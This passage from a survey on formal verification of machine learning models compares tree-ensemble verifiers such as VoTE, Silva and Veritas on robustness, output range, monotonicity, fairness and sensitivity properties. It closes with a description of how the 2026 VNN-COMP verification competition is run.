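In the example, VoTE starts with all values of $x$ and bounds the sum between 2 and 10, so the checker cannot yet decide the property. VoTE then splits on tree A. Where $x$ is at most 3, tree A gives 5 and tree B can give only 1, so the sum is exactly 6. Where $x$ is greater than 3, tree A gives 1 and tree B gives 1 or 5, so the sum is at most 6. Both pieces pass, so VoTE proves the property without splitting on tree B.

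If the property instead required a sum of at most 5, the piece with $x \le 3$ would fail at once, because its only output is 6.

Once VoTE has split on every tree, each piece has exactly one output and the checker can always give a definite answer, so the search is complete. The search depth never exceeds the number of trees, so memory use grows only in proportion to that number. The number of pieces, and with it the running time, can still grow exponentially.

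The bounds in line 2 are sound because each tree always returns one of its own leaf values, so a sum of trees can't fall outside the sum of their limits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extend this proof to the ensemble's final adjustment $p$, provided that larger sums never give smaller outputs. Dividing by the number of trees meets this condition. Softmax doesn't, although they write that it does, because raising the score of one class lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, if one class scores 0 and another scores between 0 and 1, applying softmax to the lower limits gives the first class a probability of 0.5, and applying it to the upper limits gives 0.27, so the "lower" limit is above the "upper" one. A checker can avoid this by comparing the scores before softmax, because softmax doesn't change which class comes first.

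Checking bounds first cut the time from 1,637 seconds to 2 for a collision-detection forest with 25 trees of depth 15, and from 21,041 seconds to 91 for a digit forest with 50 trees of depth 5. However, the digit test let only a 5-by-5 window of pixels change at a time.

The search order also affects how long verification takes. VoTE processes the trees in the order they appear in the model file. Within a tree, it first follows the branch that contains the smaller part of the region, because that part is more likely to turn out empty. On the digit models, this rule made the original version of VoTE about 3 to 12 times faster than always starting with the left branch or always starting with the right.

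### Silva: the same boxes in a different order

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduced Silva, which also bounds the output on boxes and splits them along the leaves of one tree after another. Silva uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on simplified descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. The simplification loses information for most programs, but boxes describe the inputs that reach a leaf exactly, because a comparison such as $x_1 \le 3$ cuts a box into two smaller boxes. Ranzato and Zanella's proof that Silva is complete relies on this exactness. Silva's method would need octagons instead of boxes for trees that compare a combination of two inputs with a threshold.

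For a classifier, Silva computes an interval for each class's score and uses the intervals to determine which classes could have the highest score. In Ranzato and Zanella's example, four classes have scores in the intervals 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The third class scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth but not the first. If the original decision was the third class, Silva has to split the box further. If it was the second, every input in the box is a counterexample, and Silva returns the box.

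Ties count as violations. For one image, changing pixels by a single brightness step changed the forest's output from a clear 7 to a tie between 2 and 7, so Silva reported that the forest was not robust there.

VoTE finishes one branch of the search before it starts the next. Silva stores unfinished boxes and first processes the one that looks most likely to contain a counterexample. This can find a violation sooner, but it doesn't help when the property holds, because Silva then has to process every box. Storing the unfinished boxes also takes memory.

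### Handing the query to a general solver

Another approach is to translate the ensemble into the input language of an existing solver. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, whose hardness proof appeared in the first section, also introduced a mixed-integer encoding for tree ensembles, with a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison. In the example, let $p_3$ be 1 if $x \le 3$ and $p_5$ be 1 if $x \le 5$. Then

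$$A = 1 + 4p_3, \qquad B = 5 - 4p_5, \qquad p_3 \le p_5.$$

The last constraint records that any number up to 3 is also up to 5. It gives

$$A + B = 6 + 4(p_3 - p_5) \le 6,$$

so the solver can prove the property without splitting. If the encoding left out $p_3 \le p_5$, the solver could set $p_3 = 1$ and $p_5 = 0$, and the maximum would be 10 again.

An SMT solver, which decides logical formulas that contain arithmetic, can work with the trees as a set of rules:

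$$(x \le 3 \Rightarrow a = 5) \land (x > 3 \Rightarrow a = 1) \land (x \le 5 \Rightarrow b = 1) \land (x > 5 \Rightarrow b = 5) \land (a + b > 8).$$

Only $a = b = 5$ gives a sum above 8. That requires $x \le 3$ and $x > 5$, so the answer is unsat. VeriGB verifies the robustness of gradient boosting machines in this way. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, its developers designed the formula so that solvers can look for different counterexamples in parallel.

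A mixed-integer solver can also find the smallest change to an input that alters the ensemble's decision. This is more informative than a yes-or-no answer at one fixed distance, but it is usually harder to compute.

### Veritas: bounds that improve over time

Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, wanted a verifier that gives a useful answer even when it runs out of time. Their tool, Veritas, looks for the combination of leaves with the largest sum. It builds a combination one tree at a time and accepts a new leaf only if its box overlaps the boxes of all the leaves chosen so far. It ranks each partial combination $s$ by

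$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g$ is the sum of the chosen leaves and $h$ adds the largest leaf that is still reachable in each remaining tree. Since $h$ never underestimates what the remaining trees can add, the highest $f$ among the unfinished combinations is always an upper limit on the ensemble's output.

In the example, the empty combination has $g = 0$ and $h = 10$. Adding a leaf of tree A gives two partial combinations, one with $g = 5$ and $h = 1$ (the leaf for $x \le 3$) and one with $g = 1$ and $h = 5$ (the leaf for $x > 3$). Both have $f = 6$, so the upper limit drops from 10 to 6 after one step, which proves the property. Completing either combination gives an actual output of 6, so 6 is the exact maximum.

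On a large ensemble, the search may take too long to complete a combination. Veritas can multiply $h$ by a factor below 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. Each completed combination comes with a real input, and the ensemble's output for that input is a lower limit on the maximum. The upper and lower limits move closer as Veritas runs, and they meet if it has enough time and memory. Veritas can also maximise the difference between two outputs, which makes it suitable for relational properties.

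Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the mixed-integer encoding, solved with Gurobi, on finding how far an input can move before the decision may change. Gurobi calculates this distance exactly, while Veritas proves that a somewhat shorter distance is safe. The times are averages per example.

| Dataset | Gurobi (s) | Veritas (s) | Distance proved by Veritas, as a share of the exact one |
|---|---|---|---|
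| covtype | 37.3 | 0.51 | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 6.47 | 90.8% |
| higgs | 2,640 | 1.45 | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 | 0.33 | 99.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30.2 | 2.21 | 85.5% |
| webspam | 36.2 | 1.34 | 94.7% |
| MNIST, only 2 and 6 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 95.1% |

Gurobi also produces upper and lower bounds while it runs, but they stayed loose until just before it finished. Its runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes.

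The comparison also included a method by Chen and colleagues that merges trees in groups, which Devos and colleagues call Merge. Merge was faster than Veritas on three of the seven datasets, but it always proved shorter distances (only 46% of the exact distance on higgs). It was also hard to control. On ten covtype examples, it took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels of merging and 11 seconds with three. With four levels, it ran out of its 8 GB of memory.

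The number of trees did not predict how long Gurobi took. The model that separates 2 from 6 has 1,000 trees and was the easiest for Gurobi, while the ijcnn1 model has 60 and took 14 times as long. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the larger model was so easy.

They left out Silva and VoTE because neither tool calculates a distance. Both only check robustness at a distance chosen in advance.

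### Silva and VoTE on handwritten digits in 2021

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2021 comparison of Silva and VoTE is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how the difficulty grows. They ran both tools on the same models, trained by Ranzato and Zanella. Each pixel could change by up to 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and each tool had 60 seconds per image on a single processor core.

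| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva (s) | Time, VoTE (s) | Memory, Silva (MB) | Memory, VoTE (MB) | Unsolved, Silva | Unsolved, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 254 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 51 | 21 | 4,479 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 | 1,234 | 52,745 | 67 | 9 | 6 |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 | 4,101 | 51,344 | 127 | 33 | 20 |
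| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 | 7,860 | 51,328 | 68 | 91 | 84 |
| Gradient boosting | 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 69 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 823 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 10 | 136 | 83 | 9,591 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 150 | 10 | 7,745 | 6,795 | 34,589 | 231 | 73 | 68 |

For random forests of depth 5, VoTE's total time rose from 3 seconds with 25 trees to 1,234 with 50 and 7,860 with 75. The second increase is proportionally smaller only because of the time limit, which stopped VoTE on 84 images, fewer than 1% of the test set. Those images accounted for about 5,040 of the 7,860 seconds, and we don't know how long they would have taken without the limit.

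The two tools differed far more in memory than in speed. On the forest with 75 trees, VoTE was 1.2 times faster but used 755 times less memory, probably because it doesn't store many unfinished boxes. Low memory use made it practical to run VoTE on 32 cores, which cut the time for this forest to 296 seconds, though 11 more images reached the limit.

Ranzato and Zanella's comparison a year earlier had mostly favoured Silva. For example, they reported that Silva took 147 seconds and VoTE took 974 for 100 boosted trees of depth 10. The 2021 result is better evidence about relative speed because both tools received identical models, but VoTE's developers ran that comparison, and Silva's developers ran the earlier one.

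In the earlier comparison, the tools' robustness figures for models of the same size differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, which Ranzato and Zanella could not explain. The difference probably came from training a separate model for each tool, because on identical models the tools found the same number of robust images whenever they solved the same number of images.

### Why ensembles of the same size differ

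The way a model was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. In 2019, VoTE needed 23,292 seconds to check 50 boosted trees of depth 10 on the digits and found them robust on 16% of the images. Ranzato and Zanella's model had the same size and almost the same accuracy, but they found it robust on 94% of the images, and VoTE later checked it in 2 seconds. Faster hardware can't explain most of the difference in time. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones, may be the cause. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in related experiments, while Ranzato and Zanella kept the default.

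Training on noisy data can also make verification slower. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training samples for their collision-detection models, verification time for a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 rose from 2,520 to 53,387 seconds, while robustness improved only from 29.6% to 32.7%. The original forest was faster to verify because many of its branches stopped short of the maximum depth, which left fewer combinations of leaves to check.

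Boosted ensembles were much easier to verify than random forests on the digits, but Ranzato and Zanella found the opposite on Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors. Verifying a random forest with 30 trees of depth 10 took 213 seconds, while verifying 30 boosted trees of depth 7 took 24,699 seconds. They suggest that small changes to an input could reach more leaves in the boosted trees.

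Accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness either. Ranzato and Zanella trained two forests to classify digits, each with 50 trees of depth 25, that differed only in the rule for choosing splits. Both were about 96.5% accurate, but one was robust on about 35% of the images and the other on about 43%. In the collision-detection forests with 20 trees, increasing the maximum depth from 10 to 20 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 94.2% but lowered robustness from 48.9% to 29.5%.

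### Sizes in studies from 2025 and 2026

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) used the mixed-integer encoding with SCIP, an open-source solver, to check random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. The time grew exponentially, or at least as a large power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth as many trees made the checks 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

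They also compared eight ways of training an ensemble on six datasets. Boosted trees were usually about ten times faster to verify than random forests, but the two kinds that were easiest to verify were less robust. They tuned every model separately, so the number and depth of the trees may explain some of the difference in time.

Training for robustness made a large difference on a card fraud dataset. When inputs could change by about 0.00015, an ordinary random forest with 77% accuracy kept its decision on only 10% of the test samples. A forest trained with Groot, a method that accounts for possible attacks when choosing each split, was equally accurate and kept its decision on 76%. The 10% figure is surprisingly low, because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen a change size meant to defeat a tuned random forest on only about a tenth of the samples it classified correctly. The result may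 therefore depend heavily on how the forest was tuned. Groot forests train quickly, but verifying them took 10 to 100 times longer than training them.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the input space a violation affects, rather than whether one exists. Its tool, XCount, divides the input space into boxes on which the output is constant, then estimates the number of boxes where changing a few chosen input features can shift the output by more than a set amount. The experiments required this estimate to be within 10% of the true number with at least 90% confidence.

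XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test instances, and the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. The instances had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. Counting violations is harder than finding one, so these sizes aren't comparable with those in the robustness studies. Verifiers can also handle more trees than the 100 here or the 125 in Gerlach and colleagues' study, since Gurobi had already solved a model with 1,000 trees in 2021.

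## Requirements other than robustness in the two kinds of model

Robustness checks are easy to apply to both networks and tree ensembles because they only test whether a decision changes. Most of the ACAS Xu properties also concern decisions, but two refer to scores, and a score in a tree ensemble does not necessarily mean the same thing as a score in a network.

### ACAS Xu with trees in place of networks

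In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check the ten ACAS Xu properties on tree ensembles. For each network, they trained a gradient boosting machine with 200 trees of depth 10 on 2 million samples, after replacing samples that violated a property. The samples recorded only the chosen advisory, not the five scores behind it.

A gradient boosting classifier picks the class with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani negated the leaf values. Negation corrects the ranking but doesn't turn the scores into costs. These classifiers normally learn through softmax, and adding the same number to all five scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. An extra tree with a single leaf that adds a very large number to every advisory's score would therefore leave the ensemble's advice the same in every encounter, but the ensemble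 would break property 1, which limits the score of "clear of conflict". A verdict on property 1 is thus weak evidence of how these ensembles behave.

Property 2, which says that clear of conflict must not have the worst score, also changes meaning for the ensemble. In two invented encounters, a network scores weak left at 0.1, the lowest of the five advisories. In the first, clear of conflict scores 0.5 and the rest score less, which breaks property 2. In the second, clear of conflict scores 0.2 and the other turns score more, which satisfies it. Both encounters produce the training label weak left, so the ensemble cannot learn the difference. Its worst-scored advisory will tend to be the one that was rarest among similar training samples.

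On property 2, the tree ensembles seem to have failed far less often than the networks. Reluplex reported violations on 35 of 36 networks. For the ensembles, one copy of the paper's results table lists 36 passes and 4 failures. These add up to 40, which matches neither the 36 networks in the original scope nor the full set of 45, so at least one number is probably wrong. If only one is wrong, there were zero, four or nine failures, which is at most a fifth of the ensembles.

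The labels had already removed most of the information that property 2 concerns, and the researchers had also cleaned the data, so the results do not show that trees are safer.

How much the cleaning helped depends on where the samples lay. If they were spread evenly over the input space, the 2 million samples for one model would fall into the properties' regions as follows:

| Property | Share of the input space | Expected samples |
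|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.02% | 396 |
| 3 | 0.0000025% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0000006% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 993 |
| 7 | 100% | 2,000,000 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 2,170 |
| 9 | 0.000003% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 69 |

With even sampling, properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 would usually have no samples. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, which a random sample almost never hits. Cleaning could therefore hardly affect these four properties directly, and an ensemble's advice in their regions would come from leaves fitted to encounters outside them. These are also the properties that require a turn or forbid "clear of conflict" at fairly short range, so anyone repeating the experiment should sample them separately.

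A fairer comparison would train networks and ensembles on the same uncleaned samples, once with all five scores as the target and once with only the advisory, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training data. The comparison would also need to report how often each model agrees with the original cost table, because a useless model can easily pass some properties. For example, an ensemble that always advised clear of conflict would pass properties 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani regretted in their 2019 paper on VoTE that there was no established benchmark for comparing different kinds of model on both accuracy and formal verification.

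Size also matters, since the developers of ACAS Xu turned to networks to save memory. An ensemble of 200 full trees of depth 10 has 204,800 leaves. With five scores per leaf and four bytes per score, the leaf scores alone for 45 such ensembles would take about 184 MB, compared with about 2.4 MB for the 45 networks.

### Predicting vehicle collisions

The 2019 VoTE paper used a case study that suits both neural networks and tree ensembles. Ehlers designed it for a neural network verifier, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reused his simulator to train random forests and gradient boosting machines. The models predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Their six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning.

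The simulator supplied 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples. The training set was ten times as large as Ehlers's because the amount of data limits how large a tree ensemble can grow, whereas a network's designer chooses its size before training. The two families may therefore need different amounts of data even when they model the same system, which complicates any comparison.

Besides robustness, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked that every output stays within a stated range:

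$$\alpha_i \le f_i(x) \le \beta_i \quad \text{for every permitted input } x \text{ and every output } i.$$

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the lower bound $\alpha_i$ is 0 and the upper bound $\beta_i$ is 1. A collision detector that always reports a 50% chance of collision satisfies this requirement, so satisfying it does not show that a system is safe. Earlier work called the requirement "global safety". In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani kept that name for consistency but warned that it might be a misnomer. The requirement was later named "plausibility of range".

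The table compares verification times for some of the forests and all of the boosted models. The robustness check covers a box around each of the 3,000 test samples, with a margin of 0.05 on inputs that mostly run from 0 to 1. The range check covers the whole input space.

| Model | Depth | Trees | Robustness (s) | Output range (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 20 | 56 | under 1 |
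| Random forest | 15 | 25 | 1,651 | under 1 |
| Random forest | 20 | 25 | 2,520 | under 1 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 20 | 26 | 260 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 25 | 69 | 917 |
| Gradient boosting | 15 | 20 | 222 | 2,910 |
| Gradient boosting | 15 | 25 | 511 | 8,750 |

Robustness took longer to verify for forests than for boosted models of the same size. The forests passed the range check almost instantly, however, while the largest boosted model needed almost two and a half hours. On models that classify handwritten digits, VoTE again proved the range for every forest in a fraction of a second, but could not prove it for any of the boosted models.

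A random forest passes so quickly because each leaf stores the proportion of its training samples that belonged to each class, and the forest averages these proportions. Every proportion is between 0 and 1, so the average is too, whichever leaves an input reaches, and the verifier doesn't need to check combinations of leaves. VoRF, the forerunner of VoTE, uses a cruder upper bound for the whole forest, the largest value in any leaf of any tree, but even that is enough here.

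The leaves of a boosted classifier contain corrections that can be positive or negative and have no such limits. Softmax then converts their sums $s_1, \dots, s_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_m}}.$$

Every term is positive and the numerator also appears in the denominator, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. This short argument proves the requirement for boosted classifiers as well, at least in exact arithmetic. VoTE took hours because its quick bounds were too loose, so it had to list the possible combinations of leaves instead.

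Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do not explain why the bounds are so loose. Their written definition applies softmax once to all the lower limits and once to all the upper limits. Both results would be valid probabilities, so the check should have passed immediately. The program may instead have bounded the numerator and denominator separately. With two classes whose scores lie between −1 and 1, this would divide a numerator of up to 2.72 by a denominator as low as 0.74, giving an upper limit of about 3.7 when the true maximum is 0.88.

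The range requirement is less trivial for models that predict a quantity, such as the braking force in the first section. If every force in the training data lies between 0 and 1, an ordinary random forest stays within that range because it returns averages of those forces. A boosted ensemble can exceed the range because it adds its trees' outputs. Suppose one tree contributes 0.8 at high speed, another adds 0.3 at short distance, and few training samples combine the two. The ensemble then predicts a force of 1.1 for a fast car near an obstacle. A ReLU network also has no output limit unless its designer adds one after the last layer.

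Törnblom's public code repository for the tool, *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)*, includes a script that runs the collision case study and uses scikit-learn and CatBoost for training.

### One form of query for tabular models

Tree ensembles are popular for tabular data, such as loan applications, in which each input is a named attribute of a person or thing. The requirements for such models often compare two cases that differ in only a few attributes. Devos and colleagues designed Veritas around a general form of this comparison:

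$$\max_{x_1, x_2} \; T_2(x_2) - T_1(x_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_1, x_2).$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are ensembles and $C$ defines which pairs of inputs are permitted. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the same ensemble, the query finds how much its output can change between two permitted inputs. If $T_1$ always returns zero, the query finds the largest output of $T_2$. Two different ensembles can represent an old and a new version of a model.

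To answer such a query, Veritas runs the search from the previous section for both inputs at once, adding a leaf to one combination and then to the other. It bounds the difference using the largest values that $T_2$ can still reach and the smallest that $T_1$ can still reach. It also applies $C$ during the search, so it can drop a partial combination as soon as no permitted pair of inputs fits it. For example, if $C$ requires an age above 60, Veritas never explores a leaf for people under 40.

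The choice of $C$ determines the requirement. For monotonicity, $C$ fixes all the inputs but one and specifies which of the remaining input's two values is larger. For fairness, it lets protected attributes differ, and for sensitivity, it lets any chosen group of inputs differ. To study dominance, we look for the attribute or group of attributes that can produce the largest change.

### Monotonicity, one threshold at a time

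The structure of trees can make some requirements, such as monotonicity, easier to verify. Consider an ensemble that predicts braking force from distance and speed. At a fixed distance, the force changes only when the speed crosses a threshold in one of the trees. To prove that the force never falls as speed rises, it is therefore enough to show that it doesn't fall at any single threshold.

A tree that doesn't compare the speed with the threshold of 20 metres per second returns the same leaf just below and just above it, so it doesn't contribute to the change in force there. If only two trees use this threshold, the verifier only has to examine those two. At some distance, one may lower the force by 0.1 while the other raises it by 0.3. The total still rises by 0.2, so this threshold causes no violation at that distance.

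Checking each tree separately would be even simpler, and it is sound, because a sum of monotone trees is monotone. But it is incomplete, since in this example it would reject the tree that lowers the force even though the ensemble as a whole is monotone.

The shortcut helps less when many trees share a threshold. This often happens because many libraries speed up training by sorting each input's values into a few hundred bins, so all the trees choose from the same limited set of thresholds. Some libraries, including XGBoost, can instead impose monotonicity during training. A verifier is still useful then for checking the library and the exported model file.

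A ReLU network's slope with respect to speed can change wherever a unit switches on or off, and where this happens depends on all the inputs. Because there is no list of thresholds to work through, network verifiers have to compare two linked copies of the network, which loses precision as described in the section on VNN-LIB 2.0.

### Fairness between individuals

Devos and colleagues define a violation of fairness as a pair of people who differ only in protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, but receive different predictions. With $P$ as the set of protected attributes, the requirement is

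$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x').$$

Trees that never test a protected attribute return the same value for two people who differ only in that attribute, so they cancel out of the difference between the two scores. The verifier still has to include them, because the decision depends on the full score. Suppose a lender approves loans with a score above zero, and the applicant's age can change the score by at most 0.3. Age can then alter the decision only for applicants whose scores are within 0.3 of zero, and the verifier needs all the trees to find out whether such an applicant exists.

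An ensemble that never tests an attribute satisfies this definition for that attribute, but it may still discriminate through a proxy, such as an occupation held mainly by women. Devos and colleagues also allow proxy attributes to differ between the two people. A person then has to decide which attributes are proxies and how far they may vary, because a verifier can't.

A requirement can also be posed without a fixed threshold. For example, an insurer that uses an ensemble to estimate its clients' health scores may want to know which attribute matters most for middle-aged women. Veritas can search for two such women who differ in only one attribute and have the largest possible difference in scores. If that attribute is protected, the insurer may have a fairness problem.

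Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe work by Bastani and colleagues that gives probabilistic guarantees of fairness, and consider such guarantees plausible for fairness but not for systems whose errors can cause physical harm. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) aims for stronger, formal guarantees that are global, meaning they don't depend on a chosen set of test cases.

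A global yes-or-no fairness check can be too strict to be informative. If age affects the score at all, some combination of attributes probably puts an applicant right at the decision boundary, and one such combination is enough for a verdict of "violated". That applicant might be someone who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) measures the degree of fairness instead.

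### Sensitivity to chosen inputs

A sensitivity requirement limits how much a chosen set $F$ of inputs can change the output:

$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \notin F \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta.$$

Unlike local robustness, this requirement applies across the whole input space instead of around one recorded example, and the chosen inputs can usually move over their full range while the others stay fixed. For example, a bank might accept that income strongly affects a credit score but want to limit the effect of a postcode. The set $F$ would then contain only the postcode.

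XCount, Naik and colleagues' tool from the previous section, estimates how many boxes violate such a limit. It counts a narrow box that contains no customers the same as a wide one that contains half of them, so the total doesn't measure the share of customers affected. To estimate that share, a benchmark would need to weight each box by how common its inputs are.

Networks can use the same definition, but counting pieces is less natural for them because their output varies within each linear piece. Part of a piece can violate the limit while the rest satisfies it, so a count of pieces would not measure the violation.

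### Dominant attributes

Devos and colleagues tested the search for dominant attributes on a model of popular YouTube videos. Its 100 boosted trees of depth 10 predict the order of magnitude of a video's views from the words in its title and description. Given a few starting words, Veritas searched for a limited number of extra words that would raise the prediction the most. Adding "big" and "trailers" to "live", "breaking", "news" and "war" raised the predicted views about a hundredfold. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised them by almost five orders of magnitude.

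Such a search returns an example and a number, and people must judge whether the number is too high. A benchmark would need to turn this into a property that either holds or does not, for example that no three added words raise the prediction more than tenfold.

Devos and colleagues also studied a football model that estimates the chance of a goal within the next ten actions. It has 126 trees of depth 10, and its inputs include a separate 0-or-1 variable for each type of action. They had to add a constraint to Veritas that only one of these variables can be 1 at a time. Otherwise, it could have returned an action that was both a pass and a shot. Fairness checks need the same constraint when the data represent, say, marital status with several 0-or-1 variables.

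A smaller model, with 100 trees of depth 4, estimates the chance that a shot will score. Veritas generated 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chances. Many were directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were near the corner flags, where scoring should be very hard. The training data contained only 11 shots from within about five metres of a corner, and 8 of them were goals. Devos and colleagues suspect that the people who labelled the data recorded a kick from there as a shot only if it led to a goal or a save, and as a pass or cross otherwise.

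The trees had fitted their data correctly, so a test set labelled in the same way would not have exposed the problem. Somebody discovered it by looking at the verifier's examples and knowing enough about football to find them odd.

### Comparing the two families on the same task

Control policies, which choose the next action of a robot or planning system, allow a more direct comparison because we can train a network and a tree ensemble to control the same system. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* reports that tree-ensemble policies were much faster to verify than neural ones and performed competitively.

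Predicate abstraction groups states by which of a list of conditions they satisfy, then determines which groups the policy can move between. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. For tree ensembles, the study uses Veritas to answer questions about the policy's choices. A condition such as "the robot is closer to the wall than to the door" links several variables, so the states that satisfy it don't form a box, and encoding such conditions for Veritas took extra work.

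The study also contributes two benchmarks. Beluga is a simplified version of a logistics problem at Airbus, in which aircraft parts travel between transport planes and a factory and wait on racks in between. Turtlebot concerns a simple robot and includes neural policies from earlier work.

In an older example, summarised by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree from a network trained to play the video game Pong and verified the tree within seconds using a general-purpose solver. A proof about the tree doesn't cover the network, so the tree has to replace the network in use. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani worked on ensembles because they doubted that single trees would be accurate enough for harder problems.

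These results favour trees where an ensemble performs about as well as a network, but they don't establish that trees are easier to verify in general. Boosted ensembles could be slow to verify even for a requirement that can be settled by algebra, and ensembles that classify images were also hard for VoTE to verify.

The table lists the main requirements for neural networks and tree ensembles. Each benchmark in its last column covers only one of the two, except the policy tasks and the collision data, which can be used for both.

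| Requirement | Neural networks | Tree ensembles | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one score | A bound on one output; easy if the limit is far from the usual outputs | A bound on a sum of leaves; has no fixed meaning for softmax classifiers | ACAS Xu property 1 (networks) |
| Output range | Needs a proof unless the last layer enforces it | Automatic for ordinary random forests; boosted models of a quantity need a proof | Collins RUL CNN (networks); collision detection, from Törnblom (trees) |
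| Required or forbidden decision | Compares scores; few inputs make splitting practical | Compares scores; easier when trees test the same inputs | ACAS Xu properties 3 to 10 (networks) |
| Monotonicity | Compares two linked copies; separate bounds are often too loose | Can go threshold by threshold; harder when many trees share thresholds | Monotonic ACAS Xu (networks) |
| Fairness | Compares two inputs that differ in protected attributes | Same definition; trees that ignore those attributes cancel out of the score difference | None established |
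| Sensitivity | Limits the change between two linked copies; violations are hard to count | Same limit; violations form boxes that a tool can count | None established; Naik and colleagues used 3,194 test instances (trees) |
| Dominant attributes | Maximises the change in output over a choice of inputs | Same search; Veritas gives upper and lower limits while it runs | None established |
| Safety of a policy over time | Many queries about the policy's choices, each costly | The same queries, usually faster; conditions that link variables need extra encoding | Beluga and Turtlebot |

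## Running and scoring a comparison of verifiers

Most of the 2026 results in the earlier sections come from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves on the same instances, then publish the result files and the scoring scripts.

### From proposal to result

The 2026 contest took about five months. The organisers invited participants in February and settled the rules in May, and researchers proposed benchmarks from April to June. By mid-July, 11 teams had submitted 13 tools, with two each from Stony Brook and Vanderbilt.

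According to its website, VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers for networks in ONNX format, properties in VNN-LIB format, and a way to generate instances from a random seed. A new seed produces different images or regions for the same benchmark, so teams can practise on one set and be tested on another. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. Some benchmarks don't change with the seed, such as ACAS Xu, which always has the same 45 networks and ten properties.

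The teams then vote on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, and those with at least one vote go into the extended track. The contest first used this split in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. Voting keeps the main ranking free of benchmarks that few tools can read, but it also lets competitors whose tools share a weakness exclude a benchmark that would expose it.

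Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost:

- 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, with no graphics processor (GPU)
- 32 virtual processors and 128 GB, with a GPU that has 24 GB of its own memory
- 8 virtual processors and 61 GB, with a GPU that has 16 GB of its own memory

In 2026, ten tools used the second machine, three used the first and none used the third.

Equal cost doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that a verifier without a GPU can work on one query per processor core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for a single query. The verifier without a GPU may therefore finish a long list of queries sooner, even if it is slower on each one. One of Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future contests is a mode in which tools process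 instances in batches.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours. Two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026, LinearizeNN with 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5. The organisers also time each tool on tiny networks and adjust its limits for the time it needs to start. This start-up time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. ACT's start-up time is more than half the 20-second limit per instance on safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers.

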